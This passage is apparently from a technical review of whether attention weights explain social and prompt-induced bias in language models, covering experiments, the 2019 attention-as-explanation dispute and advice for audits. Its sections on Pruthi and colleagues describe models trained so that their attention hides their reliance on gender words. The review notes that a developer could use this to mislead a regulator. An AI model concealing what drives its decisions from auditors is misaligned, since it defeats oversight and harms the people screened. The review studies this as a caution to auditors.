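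One possible reason is that some of the brackets, bars and colons in tables and infoboxes act as attention sinks. A table could then receive a large share of attention even when the text beside it supplied the answer. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

To see what the imbalance causes, they forced the two sources to receive equal attention at every step of generation. If the sources' tokens have total weights $m_1$ and $m_2$, each weight $a_j$ on the first source becomes

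$$a_j' = \frac{m_1 + m_2}{2\,m_1}\; a_j$$

and the second source gets the matching correction. With totals of 0.3 and 0.1, both become 0.2, and each source keeps its internal pattern. The models now mentioned both claims more often, for every pair of formats. When they still chose one side, their preference between formats did not change significantly.

Attention weights therefore appear to have a causal role in whether a model uses both sources, but little role in which source's answer it gives. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. The p-value for the increase was about 0.016, which is what a one-sided test of this type gives when all six values increase. If the test did compare the six pairs of formats, it had little power to detect a moderate change in preference. Equalizing attention also does not change the value vectors in the modified heads, so the model could still have drawn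 more usable content from the text than from the table.

### Balanced heads and persistent gender bias

Attention and behaviour also diverge when a model reasons before it answers. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to think step by step, on multiple-choice questions about gender. Each question has a stereotypical option, an anti-stereotypical option and a correct option meaning "unknown".

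For each attention head, the study calculated the log-ratio of attention on the stereotypical option to attention on the anti-stereotypical one, weighted and summed over the whole prompt. A positive score means more attention to the stereotype. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ, a model trained for reasoning, on questions from the StereoSet dataset.

The scores matched the answers well. Certain clusters of heads attended more to the stereotypical option before stereotypical answers, and the scores reversed sign before anti-stereotypical answers. The scores were close to zero before "unknown" answers. Chain-of-thought brought the scores closer to zero overall but did not make the answers reliably less biased. The next table shows the lean toward the stereotype on a scale from −1 to 1, counting only answers that picked a gendered option.

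| Model | "Unknown" answers, direct | "Unknown" answers, step by step | Lean, direct | Lean, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.6% | 74.5% | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.4% | 69.0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| QwQ | 63.9% | 63.9% | 0.35 | 0.70 |

QwQ is the clearest case. It chose "unknown" equally often with and without reasoning, but its lean toward the stereotype doubled.

Pearman and colleagues argue that the bias stays in the models' hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream. They trained small neural networks to predict from these vectors which type of answer the model would give. The predictions were poor in some of the earliest layers but accurate in most of the layers they tested, including layers where attention heads showed little preference for either option.

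This finding is weaker than the claim based on it. The probes predict the model's own answer, and they can do so from any layer where a decision is forming, whatever produced that decision. An accurate probe could just as easily be detecting that the model will answer "unknown" as detecting a stereotype. The researchers did not edit the hidden states, and they caution that data leakage could have inflated the probes' accuracy. Their figures do show that attention scores and decodable information can vary independently from layer to layer.

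Behavioural evidence gives their view some support without any probes. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly four models associated 40 occupations with men or women, first through next-word probabilities and then through prompted questions. The two sets of associations correlated at 0.94 or higher, and at 0.97 or higher with chain-of-thought. The bias can still shrink, though, because a high correlation means only that the occupations largely keep their order. On sentences where grammar determines the right answer, average bias in Llama 3 8B fell from 27.7% to 7.3% when the question came as a prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues did not measure attention and make no causal claim.

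### Gender in search models

How much attention matters can also depend on a design choice at the end of a model. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) studied five models that rank documents for a search engine. These models turn the query and the document into one vector each and use the dot product of the two as the document's relevance score. The researchers compared versions of the same document that differed only in gender wording, such as "women", "men" and "you". Versions with male words tended to score higher than those with female words.

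The five models build the document vector $d$ in one of two ways. With $x_t$ as the final vector at token $t$ and $T$ as the number of tokens,

$$d = x_{\text{CLS}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad d = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

where CLS is a special token that stands for the whole document. In the first design, the word "women" can affect the score only if attention carries its information to the CLS position. In the second, the vector at "women" is itself part of the average, and needs no help from attention.

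Activation patching gave results that fit this difference. The researchers patched activations from the higher-scoring version of a document into the lower-scoring one, one position at a time. In a compact BERT model with a CLS vector, the effect of patching the gendered word faded in later layers, while the effect of patching the attention outputs at CLS grew. In a similar model that averages its vectors, patching the gendered word had roughly the same effect across layers, and patching the attention outputs had almost none.

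That second model does show some attention effects, however. Chen and colleagues also used path patching, which traces one head's influence along a chosen route, here to the final residual stream. With this method, a few heads in the last two layers mattered in both designs. The results probably differ because activation patching changed one position at a time, while path patching changed a head's output at all positions at once. In an average over 50 tokens, each position contributes only a fiftieth, but many small effects can add up.

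Replacing these heads' outputs with their average values narrowed the gaps between versions, so the heads help cause those gaps. But for the neutral versions, the largest gaps did not shrink. In those cases the neutral word often also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?". The same heads appear to respond both to gender and to matches between query and document, so removing them could make the search worse.

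These interventions all act on a head's whole output, so they do not show whether the heads attend to different positions for "men" and "women" or retrieve different content from the same positions. Chen and colleagues traced the difference to the embeddings of the gendered words, before any attention takes place, so different content is the natural explanation to start with. They also found signs that MLP blocks play a part, but left that question for later work.

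### Why attention is hard to compare across prompts

A study that compares attention before and after a change has to rule out differences that come from the prompt's form. Adding text is enough to lower the weights on all the old tokens. Suppose the exponentials of a head's scores add up to $Z$, and the new tokens contribute a further $E$. Every old weight then becomes

$$a_j' = a_j \cdot \frac{Z}{Z + E}$$

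In "The nurse said that", "nurse" had a weight of 0.22 and $Z$ was 12.1. Four more tokens with a score of 1 each would bring its weight down to 0.12, even if the head scored "nurse" exactly as before. This dilution leaves the ratio between two old tokens unchanged, since

$$\ln \frac{a_i}{a_j} = s_i - s_j$$

A log-ratio within one head is therefore safer than a difference between weights, but averaging over heads removes this advantage. Suppose one head gives "nurse" and "engineer" weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and a second head gives them 0.1 and 0.3. The averages are 0.35 and 0.25. If new text halves both weights in the first head only, both averages become 0.2. The averages no longer favor "nurse", although the ratio within each head is unchanged.

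Multiplying layers also distorts the scores in a way that depends on text length. In the earlier three-token example without the residual, the first two tokens had rollout scores of 0.61 and 0.28, a ratio of 2.2. With six tokens, the scores are 0.41 and 0.24, a ratio of 1.7. No head in this example is biased toward any token, so the change comes entirely from the longer text.

The same confounds affect chain-of-thought, because the model's reasoning becomes part of its input before the final answer. That reasoning can dilute the attention weights on the answer options and repeat the options. Pearman and colleagues attribute the lower scores to more balanced attention, but by their definition a score near zero can also mean that a head gives hardly any attention to either option.

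Adding text to a prompt can move the existing tokens further from the position where the model answers. In a model with ALiBi, a head with a penalty of 0.1 per token lowers the score of "nurse" by 2 if 20 new tokens come between it and the end of the prompt, which reduces its weight before normalisation to 14% of what it was. Text added at the start of the prompt does not change these distances, but it moves every existing token away from the first position, where primacy is strongest. The positions of the key words can differ even between prompts of equal length, for example if the grandson comes before the grandfather in most of them.

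Attention sinks make small weights hard to interpret. If a sink's share drops from 90% to 88% and a word's share rises from 2% to 4%, the word's attention has doubled, but the head still attends mostly to the sink. In Sun and Kok's example, "A" and "B" together received 0.2% of Mistral's attention without the cue and 2.4% with it. Almost all the attention went elsewhere both times, and the paper does not report where.

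Matched prompts remove much of the problem. Chen and colleagues needed versions with the same number of tokens in the same places, so they replaced "moms", which their tokenizer splits in two, with "mothers". They changed "9 triggers of hair loss" to "9 triggers of adult hair loss" to match the male and female versions, and used a filler token where no substitute worked. For Sun and Kok's cue, the natural control is "I think the answer is (A)", which has the same length and wording. They used that sentence in their accuracy tests, but when they compared attention, they compared the cue for B with no cue.

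### Raw attention, not rollout

All six studies used raw attention weights, and none used rollout. Four of them intervened on a model, two by changing those weights and two by changing the outputs of attention heads.

| Study | Bias | Attention measure | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adiga and colleagues | Age, race, gender and others | Raw, averaged over heads | Scaled the weights |
| Genadi and colleagues | Sycophancy | Raw, for two groups of heads | Steered head outputs |
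| Sun and Kok | Suggested answers | Raw, final layer, averaged over heads | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Data format | Raw, total per source | Equalised the weights |
| Pearman and colleagues | Gender | Raw, log-ratio per head | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Gender in search | Raw, for selected heads | Patched, removed and steered head outputs |

Abnar and Zuidema applied rollout to gendered pronouns and compared its scores with BERT's preferences, but they didn't change anything inside the model. A causal test would have to be indirect, because the model doesn't compute rollout scores that a researcher could patch. The researcher would need to change the attention weights, recompute the rollout, and check whether the bias changes too.

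The format experiment comes close to such a test. Equalizing the direct attention to two sources would probably have made their rollout scores more equal too, but the models' preference between the formats hardly changed. For gender, rollout could hide the effect by averaging over heads, because the heads that tracked stereotypical answers in the Qwen models formed only a few small clusters.

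## What an attention result entitles a researcher to claim

Researchers who explain a bias by attention usually argue in four steps:

1. Tokens in a transformer exchange information only through attention.
2. Rollout measures that exchange.
3. The rollout scores differ when the model's answer is biased.
4. Therefore the difference in the scores explains the bias.

Tokens exchange information only through attention, but a bias can begin before any exchange. The embedding of "nurse", or the output of an early MLP block at its position, may already be biased towards "she", in which case attention only moves that bias to the last position.

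Attention rollout measures the flow of information between tokens only loosely, because it leaves out the content that attention heads write to the residual stream. Its scores can match the average influence of tokens over many texts and still be inaccurate for a given prompt.

The difference in scores may come from the form of the prompts, for example if one is longer or repeats an answer option. The scores can also stay the same while the bias changes.

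Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose that "nurse" has a rollout score of 0.10 when the model writes "she" and 0.05 when it writes "he". An early MLP block could have caused both differences, by making later heads attend more to "nurse" and by separately raising the logit of "she". The conclusion also depends on the premise that the bias would have been smaller if the attention weights had not changed. Researchers can test this premise only by intervening on the weights.

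A dispute that began in 2019 concerned the same gap between attention and explanation, in models much simpler than today's.

### Different attention, same answer

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and updates a running memory. A BiLSTM does this in both directions, so its vector at each word can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and the model bases its prediction on the average.

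Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For BiLSTMs, the average tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the difference arises because a BiLSTM mixes information across words, so a weight on one word's position is partly a weight on other words.

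They also reasoned that different attention weights should produce different predictions. For each text, they kept the model's vectors and searched for weights $\tilde a$ as far as possible from the original weights $a$ that left the output $\hat y$ almost unchanged. For the two-class tasks, the search amounts to

$$\max_{\tilde a} \; \text{JSD}(\tilde a, a) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lvert \hat y(\tilde a) - \hat y(a) \rvert \le 0.01$$

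where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. They often found alternatives close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. With weights that emphasised "was" instead, the probability was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006.

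The main exception was a task in which the model judged whether hospital notes described a patient with diabetes. When the model had answered yes, changing its attention usually changed the answer. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such notes are enough to identify the condition.

An output can stay the same when attention changes, for either of two reasons. First, the text may contain redundant evidence. If three words push a score by +1, +1 and −1, then weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give 0.8, and each set gives the most weight to a word that supports the answer. Second, the encoder may have copied the same information to every position. Every set of weights then gives the same average, so a researcher can learn little about the word "was" from a map that highlights it.

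In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. Removing the highest weight nearly always had the larger effect on the output probabilities, but it rarely changed the model's decision, even in models that attended to ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith think redundancy explains part of this, since any one of several sentences may be enough to show that a question is about sport.

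Serrano and Smith removed attention weights one after another until the model's decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, no other order should need fewer removals. Removing the largest weights first often changed the decision sooner than removing weights at random. But in 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ordering the weights by gradient needed fewer removals than ordering them by size for more than half the texts. Any smaller set that changes the decision shows that the attention ranking was not the best, so this comparison does not assume that gradients are correct. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

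### The reply: alternatives must come from a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the conclusion that Jain and Wallace draw from the alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number, and it would be surprising if it failed. No trained model had produced the alternative weights, so there was little reason to treat them as equally good explanations.

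Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one. This argument works well when the evidence is redundant, as with two equally negative words in a review. It does not help when the encoder has moved information between token positions, because the highlighted word may then have contributed nothing.

To meet their own standard, they trained new models to reproduce the original predictions while attending differently. For each text, the new model minimised

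$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_{\text{new}}, \hat y_{\text{old}}) - \gamma \, \text{KL}(a_{\text{new}} \parallel a_{\text{old}})$$

where TVD is the difference between the predictions, KL measures how far apart the attention weights are, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the training rewards that distance. They also trained models with uniform attention, to check whether the tasks needed learned attention at all. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

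| Dataset | Ordinary attention | Uniform attention | Trained alternative | Distance of alternative (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |

On two news datasets, models with uniform attention scored within 0.01 of models with learned attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the other four, a single trained model could match the original's accuracy with clearly different attention, though its predictions usually differed more from the original's than the text-by-text search had suggested. They say this should give pause to anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a prediction.

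Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights carry information about the words themselves by training a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation and weights the words by attention taken from another model. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from a trained alternative. They take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter.

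This test is good evidence that the original weights favour informative words. But the alternative model still classified reviews with an F1 score of 0.905, using weights that hurt the simple classifier's performance. The most likely reason is that its BiLSTM had moved the relevant information to the positions it attended to. If so, the experiment also confirms Jain and Wallace's worry that attention to a position can differ from attention to the word there.

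### Models trained to hide their use of gender

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that this possibility is a practical problem in the study of gender bias. The researchers trained models to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Most surgeons in the data were men. The researchers strengthened the link between gender and occupation by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male physicians who weren't surgeons, so that words such as "she" and "Mr." helped to predict the occupation.

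They then added a penalty for attention to the set $G$ of gender words:

$$-\gamma \log\Bigl(1 - \sum_{j \in G} a_j\Bigr)$$

The penalty falls from $0.69\gamma$ when gender words receive half the attention to $0.01\gamma$ when they receive 1%, but it does not discourage a model from using gender.

| Model | Accuracy without gender words | Accuracy, ordinary training | Attention to gender words | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention to gender words, with penalty |
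|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over single words | 93.8% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 96.2% | 1.3% |
| BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.7% | Below 0.01% |
| BERT, mean of heads | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | Below 0.001% |
| BERT, highest head | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | Below 0.001% |

Attention to gender words fell almost to zero, but accuracy stayed 2 to 3 points above what the models achieved without those words. The penalty in the last row applied to whichever head attended most to gender, so that row covers the case of an auditor who checks every head separately.

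A gap of 2 or 3 points is modest evidence that the models still used gender, but the results of a second task leave little doubt. The models had to identify a person's gender from a biography, and the researchers had used the pronouns in the biography to label the gender. BERT was right 72.8% of the time without the pronouns and 100% with them. After training with the penalty, it was still right 99.9% of the time, even though its mean attention to the pronouns fell from 80.8% to below 0.001%.

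Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that the smaller models got around the penalty. The BiLSTM passed information about gender to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. When the researchers set its remaining attention to the pronouns to zero, it still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. The model with attention over single words could not pass information between positions, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the gender words. If a weight falls from 51.4% to 1.3%, a vector about 40 times as long offsets the drop.

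The researchers also showed three graduate students 50 predictions from each of three BiLSTMs, with words highlighted by attention. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and 0% with the penalty, although the model was about as accurate as before. When the students rated how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions, ordinary attention scored 3.00 out of 4 and attention trained with the penalty scored 2.67. Three students are a small sample, but their answers agreed almost perfectly.

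### How far the results carry over to language models

Much of this evidence concerns a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. A transformer has no recurrent connections, but its early attention layers mix information across tokens, as a BiLSTM does. Raw attention in its final layer therefore has the same weakness, and several of the studies of social and prompt-induced bias rely on raw attention in later layers.

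Abnar and Zuidema proposed rollout to correct for this mixing, and none of the 2019 studies tested rollout. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* cites Jain and Wallace to support its claim that rollout does not measure a position's actual contribution. The claim is correct, but Jain and Wallace's results on single-layer attention cannot establish it.

The task matters too. A two-class model reduces a text to one number, which many sets of attention weights can reproduce. A language model assigns probabilities to a vocabulary, so arbitrary attention weights should be less likely to preserve its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that randomly shuffling the weights had more effect on question answering in Jain and Wallace's data. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a later comparison in which attention agreed with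 other importance measures on tasks with two texts, such as a passage and a question, but was not faithful on tasks with one.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports that neither side of the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions has definitive theoretical support, and that both rely mainly on experiments. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against using attention as an explanation are wrong. They isolate the part of an attention matrix that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that it has a causal role in predictions that require context. This supports using a processed form of attention as an explanation in models and tasks where attention affects the answer, but a researcher still has to show that attention affects the particular bias being studied.

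The BERT results of Pruthi and colleagues carry over most directly, since BERT is a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. They show that a model can rely heavily on a word while giving it little attention, but not how often this happens in models that nobody has trained to hide anything. Better evidence on that question comes from ordinary language models, where freezing the attention weights preserved most of a steering vector's effect on refusals.

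### Testing a description or a claim about influence

A researcher who only describes attention needs a baseline but not a causal test. Biccari and colleagues limit themselves to this kind of description. In their age-prediction models, which read 72 variables, the Dobrushin coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20, so rollout gave every output position nearly the same scores. Yet all the models explained about 69% of the variation in age. Rollout can therefore change greatly with almost no change in how well a model predicts.

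Biccari and colleagues also computed rollout in untrained copies of their models. The trained models' scores were seven to nine times further from an even share than the untrained copies' scores, so the uneven scores did not come from the architecture alone. They do not conclude that the high-scoring variables matter to the predictions. In a language model, the untrained copy needs the same mask and number of layers as the trained model, because these give certain positions higher scores even before training.

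Random variation between training runs can make two models' rollout maps differ. When Biccari and colleagues retrained a model from a different random start, the two rollout rankings had a correlation of only about 0.65 to 0.80, so a difference of similar size between two models' maps could be chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the same problem in the diabetes task, where retraining alone changed the attention to many notes of patients without the disease.

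Researchers need an independent measure to support a claim about influence, and the result can depend on how they make the comparison. On average, 50% to 78% of Biccari and colleagues' six highest-ranked variables were also in the top six of a gradient-based method, compared with 8% expected by chance. Over all 72 variables, the correlation between the two rankings was near zero. The agreement therefore supports a claim about the few highest scores, but not about the whole ranking.

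Gradients can also miss part of a word's influence. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so they measured how a word affects the output through the vectors but not how it does so by changing the attention weights. Removing the word captures both effects, and in their experiments this measure correlated with attention about as weakly as the gradients did.

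Predicting the effect of an intervention is a more demanding test, provided the researcher states the prediction beforehand. Rollout passed this test for direction when Herasimchyk and colleagues rescaled attention. Position bias moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, but the predicted changes were often far too large. A guess gets the direction right half the time, so one success in one model is weak evidence. A researcher who wants to say how much of the bias attention causes also needs to predict the size of the change correctly.

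### Testing the explanation of a single answer

Suppose a researcher claims that a model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" because of the word "nurse". The direct test is to replace "nurse", preferably with several alternatives, and see whether the pronoun changes. In a longer prompt, other words may support the same answer, so the researcher should also remove words in sets, as Serrano and Smith did. If rollout identifies the words responsible, removing words from highest to lowest rollout score should change the pronoun after fewer removals than removing them at random or in order of gradient.

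These tests show that a word affected the output, but not that attention to the word did. The researcher can separate the two by running the "nurse" prompt twice more, once with the attention weights from the "engineer" prompt and once with the value vectors from the "engineer" prompt.

| "She" remains with the engineer's weights | "She" remains with the engineer's values | What the result supports |
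|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The new content is enough, and the heads need not attend differently |
| No | Yes | The change in where heads attend is enough |
| Yes | Yes | Either change is enough, or the bias takes another route, such as an MLP block at the last position |
| No | No | The bias needs both changes, or the mixed run has disrupted the model |

Only the second row supports the claim that a shift in attention alone produced the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to artificial weights applies less here, because the model produced both sets of weights on real prompts. It still applies to combining one prompt's weights with the other's vectors. A control with unrelated words would show how much damage the mismatch does.

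### Testing a mechanism on new prompts

A claim about mechanism applies to more than one prompt. A researcher who calls a head a "gender stereotype head" implies that it does the same job on other prompts. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this kind of claim on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts that asked for simple computations with numbers, digits, dates and clock times.

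Quirke looked for four kinds of evidence about an attention head. Removing the head should damage one type of task more than others, and restoring its normal output should repair the damage. A simple classifier should identify the task from the head's output. Moving that output into a different prompt should transfer the computation, so that, for example, a subtraction prompt produces the answer to an addition.

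Qwen's heads for adding and subtracting clock times passed the first three tests. Removing the best five lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, equivalent to cutting its probability to about 15% of what it was. The drop on any other type of task was at most 0.486. For the leading head, restoring its normal output across the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

In the transfer test, Quirke moved the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation. The head's output therefore carried general information about the prompt, and the first rise was no sign that it carried "addition". Without the control, a researcher could easily have taken this test as a success too and reported a mechanism.

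In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or groups of heads passed the repair test at prompt positions, but none of them passed the transfer test. This is good evidence that removal, readability and repair are not enough to establish a portable mechanism. It is weaker evidence that no such mechanism exists, because Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and the transfer method may not be sensitive enough. In Qwen, adding a vector known to represent a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The second case is closer to the failed transfers.

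For gender bias, a comparable experiment could copy a head's output from "The nurse said that" into "The engineer explained why", without using rollout scores. If the head carries a stereotype, "she" should become more likely relative to "he". The natural control is "The queen said that", where "she" follows from the meaning of "queen". If the head's output from that sentence has the same effect, the head carries gender in general, and calling it a stereotype head would be misleading.

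### Consequences for audits

Suppose an auditor is checking whether a model that screens job applications takes gender into account. The auditor compares the model's attention maps for two copies of a CV that differ only in "Ms." and "Mr.", and the maps are identical. This does not show that the model ignored the title, because the attention heads may pass on different content with the same weights. Even if the maps show almost no attention to the title, the model may still rely on it, as the models of Pruthi and colleagues did with gender words.

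A change in the attention map does not prove that the model used a cue, because adding words to a prompt is enough to change the map. An auditor also cannot assume that a model's answer will favour the source it attends to most. In the experiment on data formats, one-sided answers usually favoured the source that received less attention.

It is better to start with the model's behaviour. The auditor can swap the title in many CVs and compare the scores, which requires no access to attention. Pruthi and colleagues used this kind of evidence when they compared accuracy with and without gender words. However, swapping tests only the cues the auditor has thought of, and a CV may also reveal gender in other ways, such as through the name of a women's college. An attention map can suggest which words to swap next, as long as the auditor does not assume that the remaining words have no effect.

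Pruthi and colleagues warn that a developer could use their method to mislead a regulator. A regulator should therefore not accept attention maps as evidence of fairness from the company that trained the model, at least without knowing what the training rewarded. Checking individual heads is also not enough, because the penalty worked when applied to the highest head as well as to the average.

An auditor with full access can test whether a word reaches the decision through attention by blocking attention to it in every layer. "Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations" reports that a BiLSTM still identified gender almost perfectly after its attention to the pronouns was cut, because information about them had already passed into the representations of other words. The same could happen in a transformer blocked only in its upper layers, since the lower layers could pass the information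 along first.
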